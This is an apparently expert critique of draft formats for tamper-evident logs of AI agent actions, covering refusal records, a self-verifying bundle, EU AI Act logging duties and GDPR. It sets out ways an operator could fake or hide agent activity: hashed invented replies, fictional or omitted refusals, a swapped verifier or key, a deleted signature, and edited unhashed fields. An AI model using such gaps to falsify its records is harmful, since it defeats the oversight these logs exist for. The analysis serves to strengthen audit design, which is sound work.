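Emirdag's records can have five outcomes: completed, failed, partially completed, reversed or awaiting confirmation. None of these covers a payment that the runtime refused to send. Mih requires a record for every decision, including refusals, timeouts and errors, on the grounds that a log of successes alone suffers from survivorship bias and can't show that a gate ever stopped anything.

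Suppose A's runtime checks account numbers against the supplier list and normally blocks about three payments a week, until an engineer turns the check off in March. A log of completed payments looks the same before and after. With Mih's records, an auditor would see that the blocked payments stopped in March and could ask why. The auditor could also check whether the runtime had blocked the right payments, and whether any that went through had the same fault as the blocked ones.

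Each record separates the reason for a decision from what happened to the action. For a payment, the record may show that the agent planned it, sent it without learning the result, or received a reply. A record may be marked "confirmed" only if it contains a digest of the reply. Each record must also state whether the gate observed the action or relied on the runtime's report. It must state whether a person or a policy made the decision, and an automatic approval doesn't count as a person's decision.

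A dishonest producer can invent a reply and hash it, so Mih's conclusion that a producer can't present an attempt as a completion holds only for producers that follow the rules. The verifier can check that the digest is present, but not that the bank sent the reply behind it. Nothing in the record shows that a person was at the keyboard, either.

Refusals are even easier to invent, because a completed payment leaves traces at company B and at the bank, while a blocked one may leave none outside the operator's systems. An operator could add a few fictional refusals each week to make its gate look effective, or leave out real ones to hide attacks. A can test for omissions by occasionally ordering a payment to an account that isn't on the list and checking that a "blocked" record appears. Other formats should still copy the requirement, because without it A can't begin to check whether the gate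 works.

### A bundle with its own verifier

Stone's file contains the session's log, a summary, a signature file, a public key and a short Python program, `verify.py`. The recipient unpacks the file and runs `verify.py` offline. If every check succeeds, the program prints "VERIFIED: This session proof is intact and unmodified."

The program comes from the party whose log it checks, so anyone who can alter the log can also replace the program with one that always prints that line. Running it also means running a stranger's code, which B's agent in particular should not do. Stone publishes the same verifier separately for companies that forbid bundled scripts, and every recipient would be better off using that copy.

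An attacker who rewrites the log can also replace the enclosed key, as with any key that arrives with the data. Replacing the key may be unnecessary, because the signature is optional. If the bundle has no signature, or the recipient's computer lacks the library for checking one, the verifier skips that step and still exits with the success code. An attacker could therefore pass verification by editing the log, recomputing the hashes and deleting the signature.

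The hashes also cover less than a reader would expect:

```
Covered by each row's hash   row number, session, action type, tool,
                             cost, time, previous row's hash
Not covered                  inputs, outputs, error message
```

Someone could change the account number in the inputs of a payment call, or delete an error message so that a failed call looks successful, and every hash would still match. Stone left these fields out of the hash on purpose, so that operators can shorten outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. But the draft also says that storing an agent's JavaScript gives cryptographic proof of exactly what code ran, even though the code and its digest are both in the inputs, which the hash doesn't protect. Adding a digest of the full inputs and outputs to each row would solve this and still let operators shorten the copy that people read.

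The draft's verification steps have another gap. One step checks that the rows of the log link together, and another checks the signature on a digest of the whole session, but no step recomputes that digest from the rows. If it followed the steps literally, even a verifier with the right key would accept an invented log paired with a genuine signature from an earlier session.

So the bundle alone can reveal accidental damage or a careless edit. If B gets the key from a source it trusts, uses its own verifier and adds the missing comparison, it also learns that the key's holder signed this sequence of tools, costs and times. B still won't know that the calls took place, as Stone acknowledges.

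### Verifiable Credentials

Stone suggests that a bundle could also be sent inside a Verifiable Credential, a format for signed claims about a person, organisation or thing. The format comes from the W3C, the web's main standards body. An issuer signs the claims, a holder keeps the credential, and a verifier checks it when the holder presents it. For example, a university could issue a digital degree that the graduate shows to an employer without involving the university.

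The credential format suits lasting facts better than events. A could issue a credential that allows its agent to pay suppliers up to 20,000 euros, and B could check it with every order. Emirdag's draft uses credentials this way. At its highest identity level, a record must refer to at least one credential that connects the agent's authority to the person or company it acts for. Wrapping Stone's log in a credential could give it an identifiable issuer and a widely used signature format, but would not make its contents more reliable.

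### What the EU AI Act asks of logs

Articles 12 and 19 apply only to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and some AI in products covered by EU safety law. Paying a company's suppliers doesn't appear to be a listed use, so A may have no duty under either article.

Article 12 requires the system to be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its life. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its sale and supervise its use. The article doesn't list particular fields for most systems, but the logs of remote biometric identification systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

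Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law requires.

The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Mih nevertheless told the SCITT group in a July presentation that Article 12 would become enforceable in nine days.

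Neither article requires signatures, hash chains or other tamper-evidence, or an independent custodian. Article 19 assumes that the provider keeps its own logs. An ordinary log file could meet both articles if it recorded the right events and the provider kept it long enough. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator might take that to include protecting the logs from intruders, but the requirement would be hard to apply to an operator that edits its own logs.

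Several of the drafts' legal claims don't match the text:

| Claim | What the Act says |
|---|---|
| Emirdag describes Article 12 as "tamper-resistant logging" | Article 12 requires automatic logging and doesn't mention tampering |
| Stone says AIVS satisfies Article 19's content requirements | Article 19 is about keeping logs, and the rules on content are in Article 12 |
| Birkholz and colleagues match their signed envelope to Article 19 | Article 19 doesn't require a signature |
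| Birkholz and colleagues say Article 19 gives authorities access to logs | That duty is in Article 21 |

The conversation draft's survey supports the narrower reading. It says that all the frameworks it covers require protection against unauthorised changes to logs, but its examples are the payment card industry's security standard, the US government's cloud rules, an auditing standard and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, not the AI Act. A company that handles card payments may therefore have a legal or contractual reason to protect its logs that is unrelated to AI.

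The case for these formats is stronger for refused actions. When a gate blocks an agent's attempt to do something dangerous, the refusal is plausibly an event "relevant for identifying" a risk under Article 12. If so, a high-risk system that kept no record of refused actions might not comply, even if it signed the rest of its log properly.

### Full records and data protection

An investigator would like every prompt, document and reply to be kept for years, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies keep only the personal data their purpose requires, and only for as long as it requires. People can often demand that their data be deleted, though exceptions include data that a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. Article 19 of the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless data-protection law provides otherwise, so it does not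 permit companies to keep everything.

This problem is most serious for the conversation format because it can record whole prompts, tool results and the model's reasoning. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, to meet the most common requirement among the frameworks they surveyed. They also warn that retention must be balanced against data minimisation. A company not subject to those other frameworks would need its own justification for the longer period.

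Mih and Emirdag reduce the problem by leaving sensitive content out of the record. In Emirdag's draft, the operator replaces a sensitive field before signing with a "redaction receipt" that contains the SHA-256 digest of the original value. Someone who is later given the value can check it against the digest. For payments, credit decisions and regulated data, the custodian must refuse any record without at least one receipt. A record could satisfy this rule with one receipt for a phone number and still have the supplier's name and address in its summary, despite the draft's claim that the rule keeps personal data out of those records.

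The digest may also reveal the value it replaced. A laptop can hash all of the about 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century in well under a second and check which one matches. The usual remedy is to hash each value with a long random number and store that number outside the log. Deleting both the value and the number then makes guessing impractical, although a data-protection authority might still ask whether the rest of the record identifies the person.

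Deletion is harder once a record is in an append-only log. The Emirdag draft requires write-once storage and says that nobody can delete an admitted record, but it leaves erasure requests to the custodian without explaining how to comply. It suggests that a record can be verified without its content. The links in the chain can be, because they depend only on digests in the header, but the operator's signature covers the content itself. If the custodian erased the content, A could still check the chain and the custodian's log receipt, but not the hosting firm's signature, which is the evidence A would most want in a dispute with the firm.

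RFC 9995, a standard published in July 2026, lets the operator sign a digest of the content instead of the content itself, so the signature can still be verified after the content is gone. A could then keep the payment records in its own database, delete them when the law requires, and leave only signed digests with the custodian. The signed digests still raise a privacy concern, because their headers show when each agent acted and how often. If an agent works for one person, that may be personal data too.
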